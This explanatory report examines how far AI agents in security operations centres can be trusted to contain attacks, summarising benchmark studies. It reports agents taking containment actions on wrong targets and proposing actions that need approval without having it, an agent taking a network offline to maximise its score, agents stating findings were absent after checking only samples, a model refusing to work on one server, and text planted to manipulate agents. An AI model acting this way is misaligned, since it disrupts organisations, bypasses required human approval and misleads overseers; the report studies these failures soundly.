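# Limits of autonomous response by AI agents in cybersecurity operations

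## What does an AI agent in a security operations centre do, and when does it act on its own?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations employ their own team, some hire an outside provider, and many do both. AI agents now do part of the team's work. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through software tools. It can read a warning about a suspicious login, search the related records, judge whether an attack is under way and, if the organisation has given it the means, cut the affected computer off from the network.

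SOCs want AI agents in large part because of the volume of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because analysts had too much else to do. Letting an agent read those alerts is easier than deciding what it may do next without asking anyone.

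### One alert, from login to recovery

Suppose someone signs in to an employee's work laptop at two in the morning, over a remote connection from a country where the employee has never worked. Twenty minutes later the laptop connects for the first time to the server that handles the company's card payments. A thief may have the employee's password, or the employee may be on holiday and need last month's payment figures to finish a sales report.

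Either way, the night's activity produces telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts generate and that defenders can inspect. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the laptop records the login and the program that opened the connection. The firewall and the payment server keep their own logs. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects all these records and checks them against detection rules. A rule might match a login from a new country followed within an hour by a first connection to a payment system. When the records match a rule, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack.

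*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing system, including a login. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security policy. The alert establishes two events, and the SOC has to find out whether they add up to an incident.

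The first step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts triage alerts and pass harder cases to more experienced colleagues for investigation. NIST advises against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggests weighing factors such as how critical the affected system is and how far the activity has progressed. This alert ranks near the top because it involves the payment server.

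The next step is investigation, which means finding out which program on the laptop opened the connection, whether any data left the payment server, and whether other machines have communicated with the same foreign address. Someone might also phone the employee.

If the answers suggest an attack, the SOC moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. It could isolate the laptop, disable the account, block the foreign address, or do all three. Timing matters because containment can alert the intruders. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warns that intruders may be monitoring an organisation's communications to learn whether anyone has noticed them, and advises responders to isolate systems in a coordinated way and to talk by phone. Intruders who realise they have been found may move to other machines to keep their access, or release ransomware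 widely before the network goes offline. So if the thief already controls three other computers, cutting off the laptop alone could be worse than waiting ten minutes to find the rest.

The last two stages are eradication and recovery. Eradication, NIST's term for removing the attacker, means deleting malware, disabling the accounts the attacker used and closing the hole that let the attacker in. Recovery means restoring systems from clean backups or rebuilding them, changing passwords, and confirming that everything works normally again. When NIST published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two, but Nelson and colleagues now say that recovery often takes weeks or months. A few minutes rarely matter in these stages but can matter a great deal during containment, which is where the pressure to let software act by itself is strongest.

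### Playbooks and agents

Software that responds to attacks automatically is older than AI agents. Many SOCs use a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which connects the team's other tools and runs response procedures written in advance, called playbooks. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a technical standard from 2023, defines a playbook as a workflow of security actions that follows a set logic and can be started by a person, a schedule or an event. NIST also uses the word for written steps that people follow by hand. A playbook for the laptop might isolate the computer, open a ticket and page the analyst on duty if a login from a new country precedes a first connection to a payment system.

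NIST treats automatic containment as ordinary practice. In its guidance, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider configuring their tools to quarantine malware or move a compromised computer to an isolated network automatically. They add that incident handlers should still be able to choose and carry out containment manually.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes agents, which adjust their approach as they go, from older security automation, which executes predefined patterns. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, reasons over the result and decides on the next step, often many times before it finishes. Given the laptop alert, an agent might start with the EDR records and find that a reporting program opened the connection. It might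 then check whether the employee had booked leave, and look for earlier logins from the same address. A different first result would have led it to different checks.

The laptop playbook would isolate both the holidaymaker and the thief, because both meet its two conditions. It would also miss a thief who waited until the next day to contact the payment server. Mohsin and colleagues argue more generally that rigid, predefined rules often fail to adapt to unforeseen attack patterns.

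But the rigidity has an advantage, because someone decided in advance which conditions justify isolating a computer, and anyone can read, test and dispute those conditions. Nobody can list in advance every chain of reasoning that might lead an agent to the same command. An organisation can still decide which tools the agent has, and which of them it may use only after an authorised person agrees, a rule called an approval gate. An organisation can also combine the two kinds of automation, since Nie and colleagues list SOAR platforms among the tools that agents can call. The agent then investigates and picks a playbook, and the playbook's steps stay fixed.

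### What each response action interrupts

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* includes a catalogue of more than 100 actions for containing and removing intruders, with the risks of each. Six common kinds of action cover the laptop case, listed roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Action | In the laptop case | What it interrupts | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Drop traffic to and from the foreign address | Anything legitimate behind the same address | Delete the block, or let it expire |
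| End a session | Cancel the account's current sign-ins | Work in progress, until the user signs in again | Nothing to undo |
| Disable an account | Lock the employee's account | Mail, files and any program that runs under the account | Unlock the account |
| Isolate a computer | Cut the laptop off from the network | All network use on that machine | Release it remotely, in most cases |
| Shut down a server | Turn off the payment server | Every payment, and every system that relies on the server | Restart it; the contents of memory are gone |
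| Restore a system | Rebuild the laptop or server from a backup | The whole system while the work lasts | Difficult; newer data is lost unless someone kept a copy |

The milder actions can also be less effective. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains why ending a session is not immediate. A user who signs in to Microsoft 365 holds an access token, which opens the applications, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens as the old ones expire. Administrators can revoke the refresh token but not an access token already in use, which lasts an hour by default, so a thief may keep access for most of an hour. Microsoft describes a mechanism called continuous access evaluation that is meant to invalidate access tokens sooner. A thief who still has the password can also try to sign in again, so a SOC will often disable the account as well. MITRE's *Evict*, part of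 a catalogue of defensive techniques, distinguishes locking an account, which disables it temporarily, from revoking a credential, which deletes it permanently.

Isolation is the action that comes up most in arguments about agents. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the manual for its Defender EDR product, the software disconnects the computer from the network but keeps its connection to the Defender service, so the SOC can still monitor the machine and release it with a button. The release usually works, but Microsoft warns that computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation, and recommends selective isolation for them. Some isolated machines stop responding. For certain versions of Windows, an administrator can then download a script that forces the release. The script works only on that machine and expires after three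 days.

Isolation stops the intruder from sending commands, but automated actions that need no live contact may continue, according to CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025). For example, malware that has already begun encrypting the laptop's files could finish offline.

The damage from a mistaken action depends on the machine it targets. If an agent isolates the employee's laptop by mistake, one person loses a night's work. The same command sent to a server that hosts virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V software blocks network traffic to all of them. Security staff use the term "blast radius" for how much of the organisation an action can disrupt if it is wrong. CISA therefore tells responders to establish what a machine does, who uses it and what that person's role is before they isolate it. To follow this guidance, an agent needs to know more than the machine's network address.

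Shutting down or restoring a system has more serious consequences still. CISA advises ransomware victims to power a machine down only if they cannot disconnect it from the network, because powering down erases the evidence held in memory. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service, so many human analysts could not turn off the payment server on their own authority either.

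### Four degrees of autonomy

People who disagree about "autonomous" response often have different arrangements in mind. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. The agent advises. It reports that the laptop looks compromised and recommends isolation, and an analyst decides and does it.
2. The agent acts after approval. It prepares the isolation command, which runs once an authorised person agrees.
3. The agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. The laptop goes offline at once, and an analyst who sees a mistake can halt or reverse the action.
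4. The agent acts and reports afterwards. The analyst reads about it in the morning.

These degrees follow the scale that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts from older research on automation, but leave out its bottom level, at which a person does everything. At Ghanem's equivalent of the third degree, the agent may act only within bounds that an accountable person has set beforehand. The third and fourth degrees differ less in practice than they appear to. An analyst working alone at two in the morning with a long queue may have no time to use their right to intervene, so in effect they only receive a report afterwards.

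A single agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that queries EDR records freely. It carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second AI agent has checked its reasoning. Some other commands run only after a human analyst clicks an approval button. It therefore makes more sense to assess autonomy for each action than for the agent as a whole.

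How to assign the degree is less settled. Mohsin and colleagues propose a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is the agent's autonomy, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the trust that analysts place in the system, all on the same scale, and the two λs are weights. Trust depends on the system's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. The following examples use weights of 0.5 and invented scores. Isolating the laptop, with complexity and risk at 0.4 and trust at 0.5, gives an autonomy of 0.8. Shutting down the payment server, with complexity at 0.8, risk at 1 and the same trust, gives 0.55, which seems sensible. But risk has less effect as trust rises, and none when trust is complete. With trust at 0.9, the server shutdown scores 0.91, which is in the band that Mohsin and colleagues reserve for full autonomy.

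That is a serious flaw, because a good record makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens. Ghanem's approach is better. It sets a ceiling for each action and gives most weight to reversibility, which "converts an error into a cost". Isolating a production machine can reach the third degree if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise it stays at the second.

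Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and concluded that the field had built agents that can act but not yet agents with limited authority. Vendors are expanding autonomous response anyway. Microsoft, for example, now lets Defender isolate computers by itself.

The argument for the third and fourth degrees is speed, because a thief on the payment server can keep working while the analyst is asleep. The arguments against them are that the agent can misjudge a situation, cutting off the wrong machine can do harm, telemetry has gaps, and attackers can plant text that the agent follows as instructions. There are also the questions of who has the legal authority to let an agent act on a system and who is liable for its mistakes.

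## How often do agents judge a security incident correctly?

An agent can misjudge the late-night login to the laptop in two ways. It can mistake an employee on holiday for a thief (a false positive) and cut them off from the network, or mistake a thief for the employee (a false negative) and let the theft continue. Researchers have measured both errors, with results ranging from almost perfect to very poor. The results depend largely on how much of the evidence the agent has to find for itself.

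### Sorting real alerts from false ones

Agents do best when they are given an alert together with the evidence they need to judge it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built SIABench, a benchmark that includes a triage test. They ran two standard intrusion detection tools over recorded network traffic from two public datasets and kept 135 of the resulting alerts, 55 for real attacks and 80 false alarms. The agent received one alert at a time with the matching traffic and had to decide whether the alert was real or false. The table adds up the results from both datasets for the four models tested on triage.

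| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alarms recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 (98%) | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 (95%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 (93%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 (85%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |

The two columns matter more than overall accuracy. GPT-5 never mistook harmless traffic for an attack, so it looks like the better choice for an agent that can isolate computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer attacks, which would matter more for an agent that only closes false alarms. But the models differ by only two missed attacks out of 55, which is too small a difference to base a choice on.

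In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), models recognised malicious activity 93% of the time on average and misjudged harmless activity as malicious less than 1% of the time. The attacks were simple, such as repeated password guessing. Some models often answered that they were uncertain, which SIABench's true-or-false question does not allow. The benchmarks OpenSec and SOCpilot test the separate skill of knowing when to hold back.

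The results are much worse when the agent has to find the evidence itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The agent started with only one alert and had to choose its own searches before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with the same underlying model. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

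The agents' search records suggest why. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search may find nothing because the agent looked for the wrong thing. In the laptop case, an agent might search for malware and close the alert when it finds none, even though a thief with a working password doesn't need malware.

Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though an analyst may never look at a dismissed alert again.

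Tsegai and colleagues then built a design that addresses these faults. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This cut the misses to 3.1%, but analysts had to look at 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the ordinary designs. A small open-weight model did almost as well in the same arrangement, so how the investigation was organised seems to have mattered more than the model.

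That success is much less impressive than it seems, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than the new design. The failures are more informative, because the best ordinary design missed about 91 attack alerts, and nearly all of them must have been easy ones from these two rules.

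### Investigating a whole incident

Triage ends in a single verdict, but good containment also depends on an investigation that finds out how the attacker got in, which machines they reached and what they left behind.

Earlier benchmarks tested parts of this work. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) covered malware analysis and included multiple-choice questions about threat reports. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) came closer to an investigation because agents had to answer its 7,542 questions by querying 57 tables of security logs from a Microsoft cloud environment. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1.

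The larger part of SIABench is a set of 25 investigations with 229 questions in total, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. The agent receives evidence such as a copy of a computer's memory or a recording of network traffic, and examines it with command-line tools. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 81.7% of the questions in each investigation correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in 5. Both models failed most often because of an earlier failure. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer any of the questions about what the PDF does.

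Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic in *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud servers over real network connections by guessing passwords, exploiting known software flaws and planting a malicious software package. They then took a snapshot of each server's disk. The agent could read the snapshot and the output of a security product. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, and the rest changed the disk without triggering one. The agent had to describe the intrusion and the server's weaknesses and propose a repair plan.

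The grading used 280 checkpoints, each worth up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and tracing its cause) and up to two for planning (a correct remedy and a complete one). Of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, an average of 72.4%. No model fully detected and remedied the intrusion on any server.

Even that average is generous, because Wang and colleagues left out the server with the malicious package, which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on, apparently for safety reasons. A SOC that got no report would count it as a zero. Scored that way, the model averages about 65% across the ten servers, below the 68% of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which completed all ten.

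The models were better at following up alerts than at finding what the alerts didn't point to. On average they earned 75.4% of the detection points for malicious programs, files and network addresses, which tend to trigger alerts, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an attacker return after a restart or a clean-up. An agent might therefore delete a program that is mining cryptocurrency but overlook the scheduled task that will reinstall it. The alternative may be much worse, since a conventional scanner that matches files against lists of known threats earned 2.1% on persistence mechanisms.

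All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Wang and colleagues found that the plans were usually incomplete rather than wrong. An agent would recommend stopping the malicious program but leave out changing the passwords it had stolen or blocking the connection it used to send data out. The agents also rarely proposed checking that the server's normal services still worked afterwards. Acting alone, such an agent might close an incident that was still going on, or break something without noticing.

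Partial investigations would be less dangerous if agents made clear how little they had examined. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave two general-purpose agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, read-only access to a company's live Amazon cloud environment. The 28 tasks included identifying which accounts could read the company's stored files. Claude Code found 34.0% of the known findings, weighted by importance, and Codex found 28.1%.

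The researchers work for Sola Security, whose own product scored 54.9%, and the "known findings" were only those that at least one of the three systems had found, so the comparison between the products deserves some suspicion. Both agents would check a small sample and then state flatly that something did not exist, which is more worrying than the scores. In one task, Claude Code reported that none of the company's Amazon storage buckets had an access policy. It had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, and 65 buckets had a policy that let anyone read them. It disclosed the sample size in a separate data field, not in the answer itself. An agent that closes an alert because a search came back empty makes much the same mistake.

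The hardest tests give the agent no alert. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) had agents search databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records for traces of an attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events in every category of attacker behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did so in none. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of 11 models passed, with each hunt limited to 50 database queries.

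The 3.8% figure sounds worse than it is, because one intrusion can produce many log records, and a responder who has found a few of them may already know which computer to isolate. *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, an article in the trade publication MSSP Alert, reports an average success rate of 46% for the same model, evidently on a different measure. Kumar is also the chief executive of Simbian, which sells a security operations platform and so has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

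### Defending against a live attacker

In all these tests, the evidence does not change while the agent reads it. By contrast, in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), agents defended practice networks while another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, attacked those networks. The defenders could change passwords, stop programs, rewrite firewall rules and isolate machines without asking for approval.

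On a network of 30 computers with no defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 "flags", planted items that stand for stolen data. When a single agent with control of every machine defended the network, the attacker captured none, and the defence cost about a dollar in model fees. But the agent had set the firewalls to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only the flags that the attacker failed to capture, so the agent scored 100% with a defence that would have taken a real company offline.

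Two further trials used professional training exercises. The defenders started half an hour before the attacker, with a map of the network and administrator passwords for every machine. In the first exercise, set on a corporate network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 changed all the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found the defender's commands in the logs, and read the new passwords from them. The defence slowed the attack from 4 hours to a little over 12 and limited it to 6 machines instead of 11, but the attacker still took control of the network.

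The second exercise covered a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender detected the attacker within 32 minutes, blocked it everywhere within 48, and lost no machines. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can carry out a whole response alone. However, alias2-mini, a much weaker model, also lost no machines in this exercise, even though it had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones under attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections. They ran each combination of exercise and defending model only once, so luck may also have contributed.

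Some of the agents also locked themselves out, and an agent that is locked out can't undo that or its other mistakes. One blocked all traffic to a web server before adding an exception for its own connection. Another switched off password logins on its own machine without setting up a key to replace them, and was locked out for the rest of the exercise.

### How far to trust the scores

The highest investigation scores come from a test whose answers the models have partly memorized. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what agents achieve for a given amount of money. Its defence test was Boss of the SOC, a public competition from 2017 in which players search a fictional company's logs for traces of a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The researchers then gave the models only the questions, without the logs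 or any tools.

| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

If a model earns half the points without seeing any evidence, the answers were probably in its training data. Memorization can't easily explain the whole result, though, because GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 showed little prior knowledge of the answers and still did very well once they could search. The full test was also easier than a real incident, because the agents received the answers to earlier questions for 23 of the 31 tasks, and a hint after each wrong answer.

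SIABench has a similar problem, since people have published solutions to its training scenarios. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the scenarios and renamed the files. They also tested some models on exercises published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four of these exercises, but at least three of the four were easy. GPT-4o got 37% on a harder set of seven, compared with an average of 58% on SIABench itself. Because the exercises differ, memorization may not explain all of the drop.

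Three language models graded the SecRespond reports, and all three were also among the models under test. This overlap seems to be less of a problem than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues found no marked tendency for a grader to favour its own family of models. A human security expert also regraded a sample covering 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' marks, and the two sets of marks differed by only 0.15 points on average.

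A more serious limitation is that the evidence in these tests is usually intact. Jajodia and colleagues state this as an assumption of SIABench, but real intruders delete logs, and many organisations never recorded the relevant activity. According to *HunterAgent* (2026), agents without firm constraints tend to fill such gaps with invented links that sound plausible but could not have happened, such as a malicious program running before it has been fully written to disk. SecRespond's attackers did erase some of their traces, so its scores are probably a better guide than SIABench's to how agents perform when evidence is missing.

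It is also hard to know what a good score would be. The expert who checked the SecRespond grading did not attempt the task, and the 14 security professionals and researchers who reviewed SIABench rated its questions without solving the investigations. A SOC therefore can't use either benchmark to judge whether 72% is better or worse than its own analysts would do. SOC teams in the survey that Mohsin and colleagues cite never looked at 67% of their alerts, so even an agent that misses 40% of attack alerts could still be useful for reading alerts nobody else would read. This doesn't justify letting agents isolate computers, because a mistaken isolation can take a server offline, while leaving an alert unread can't.

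A model's score can also change unexpectedly. Kassianik and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra after OpenAI changed the verification status of the researchers' account. Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% and Terra's from 92.1% to 77.9%. The researchers could not tell whether the account's new status, a change on OpenAI's side or something else caused the drops. An organisation that gives an agent new powers because of a test result would have to keep repeating the test.

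### What newer models do better

Newer models are more persistent. In SIABench, GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, usually after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, got stuck repeating itself on most questions, which the best current models seldom do. Newer models also cope better with attackers who disguise their work. GPT-4o answered 51% of the questions about hidden or encoded material correctly, compared with 74% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confident wrong answers have fallen more slowly, from 19.2% of questions with GPT-4o to 14.9% with GPT-5 and 11.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

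SecRespond shows steady gains within some model families. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, detection rose from 69.5% to 79.0% and planning from 56.4% to 65.7%, although the refusal inflates the later figures. Newer models do not always do better, however. Kimi K2.6 planned worse than Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5.5, one of the newest models tested, was among the weakest planners.

Kassianik and colleagues found that doubling the budget for each investigation raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only slightly, from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model made more than 4,000 tool calls at either budget, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 and scored 20 points higher.

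Agents improve more when they get better instructions. Wang and colleagues gave some of them a written procedure based on the habits of human incident responders, with no information about the particular servers. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning for them from 49% to 75%. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. So part of the planning gap comes from agents not knowing the routine, and a SOC can fix that part by writing the routine down. But the procedure can also narrow the search. GLM-5.1's detection fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, probably because it stopped after completing the listed steps and missed traces they didn't cover.

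Treating "not found" as "not there" has been a more persistent mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra both made it, though they are much newer than the models in SIABench. The redesign by Tsegai and colleagues reduced the resulting errors by making it harder to justify dismissing an alert, but only on one attack scenario, and by sending more alerts to people.

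## Do agents hold back when evidence is thin or approval is missing?

An agent may correctly conclude that a thief is using an employee's password and isolate the employee's laptop, but then cause an outage by blocking the company's payroll site because the thief opened it once. Most of the tests described so far measure whether agents can find attacks. Far fewer measure whether agents show restraint by leaving alone whatever the evidence doesn't implicate and waiting for approval where the organisation requires it.

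### Containing the wrong targets

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulator that gives agents real containment tools and records how they use them. A language model plays the attacker and must follow a fixed sequence: send a phishing email, use the stolen password, move to another machine, read data and try to send it out. The defending agent has 15 steps, and the attack advances while it investigates. The agent can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report.

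Only executed actions count as containment, so an agent that writes "isolate this computer" in its report but doesn't isolate it gets no credit. A program compares every isolation, block and reset with the scenario's list of correct targets.

Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each. Depending on the model, 45% to 82.5% of episodes contained at least one wrong containment. Every model also identified the real threat when it acted. A companion article, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), extends the results to eight models. The share of wrong actions in the table is calculated from the reported ratio of wrong to correct actions.

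| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong share of all containment actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 31% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 44% |

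The rate per episode is much higher than the rate per action because agents take several actions in an episode, and a single mistake counts against the whole episode. If each action had a 31% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be 52% for two actions, 67% for three and 84% for five (1 − 0.69ⁿ for n actions). GPT-5.2 could therefore choose the right target more than two times in three and still make a mistake in most episodes.

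Claude Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in fewer episodes than the other three original models, mainly because it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. The attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15. When Sonnet 4.5 did act, 18 of 25 episodes included a mistake, and its actions were wrong as often as GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 Codex is a better example of restraint because it acted in nearly every episode and only 17% of its actions were wrong. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a wrong containment in 37 episodes, about twice as many as Sonnet 4.5.

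Barnes suggests that the models follow habits learned in training. All eight started with nearly the same actions whatever the scenario contained. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and human resources sites, and it took 62.5% of its containment actions without first looking at trustworthy evidence about the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at such evidence first for 72% of its actions, more than any other model, but looking first is evidently not enough.

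Some of the containments that the answer key marks as wrong are debatable. For example, GPT-5.2 often isolated the machine that the attacker would move to next, and a human responder might do the same. No human analysts took the test, so nobody knows how many wrong containments they would have made.

Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, although the article describes the models as acting in episodes "they should have left alone". OpenSec therefore tests whether an agent picks the right targets during an attack, and can't show whether it would leave the holidaymaker's laptop alone. Every episode also contains text planted to manipulate the agent, so some wrong actions may result from manipulation rather than haste.

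The test conditions may have made the models look less careful than they can be. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, each reply was limited to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did no extended reasoning. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools.

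OpenSec also gives each episode a total score, which is a poor guide to restraint. An agent earns a point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, but the penalty is capped, and an agent loses no points for failing to contain the attack. It can therefore score well by isolating almost everything. This doesn't affect the percentages in the table, which are based on simple counts.

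The number of test cases is unclear. A version of Barnes's paper dated 3 February 2026 describes 40 cases, all of standard difficulty. The companion article describes 60 cases, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but reports 40 standard-difficulty episodes for each model. Each standard case may have run twice, which would explain these figures but mean that the results rest on only 20 different incidents.

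The February version also gives higher error rates for the same four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong containment action in 72% of episodes instead of 45%, and Gemini 3 in 97% instead of 57.5%. In both sets of figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate of the four and all four models make frequent mistakes, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

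A more recent exercise shows that an agent can also hold back at the wrong moment. In an incident simulated for *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent contained the wrong one of two remote-access gateways. A second agent traced the attack to the other gateway and asked the lead to contain that one instead. The lead said it could not authorise the change, and the wrong gateway stayed in the final record. This is a single case, but it suggests that telling agents to respect authority could also stop them from correcting their own mistakes.

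### Proposing actions that need approval

OpenSec agents may use any of their tools without approval. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when some actions need it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 received the details of 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector organisation's SOC, with identifying details removed. For each incident, they also received a list of five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address and restore a computer. The list marked isolating and restoring as needing approval. The models proposed plans for an analyst to review and carried nothing out.

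Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once without the organisation's rules in its instructions and once with them. A plan broke the rules if it contained an action that needed approval and the incident file showed no approval for it.

| Model | Plans breaking the rules, without the policy text | With the policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

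Adding the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 far worse. Nearly all of the change came from restoring computers, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed without approval in 65 plans before the rules were added and 173 afterwards. Two of the four rules concern restoring a computer, so the text may have made that step seem expected, but Barbieri and colleagues did not test the cause. The result was repeatable, with the rate staying between 87.0% and 87.5% when they repeated the test three times.

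These figures probably overstate the models' tendency to ignore the rules, because a model could return only a list of actions, with no way to write "restore this computer if the manager agrees". A SOC often wants an agent to suggest actions to the person who can approve them.

Barbieri and colleagues then passed every plan through a rule checker, an ordinary program with no language model in it. The checker can add a required action, insert a step that must come earlier, or remove an action that lacks approval. For example, if a plan contained only an unapproved "restore the computer" action, the checker would insert evidence collection before it and then remove the restoration. In the 800 plans for real incidents, only the approval rules applied. The checker removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), so the study provides much more evidence about recovery than about containment.

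By the same rules, the human analysts committed no violations in any of the 200 incidents, almost entirely because of how the study recorded approvals. The analysts' records contain no restorations, so the analysts could not break the rule behind most of the models' violations. The records do show isolations in 191 incidents, but Barbieri and colleagues did not have the approval logs. They took the approvals from the table that translates the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions, which in effect assumes that every isolation was approved. If the study had counted missing approval records as violations, the analysts would have broken the rules in 191 of the 200 incidents.

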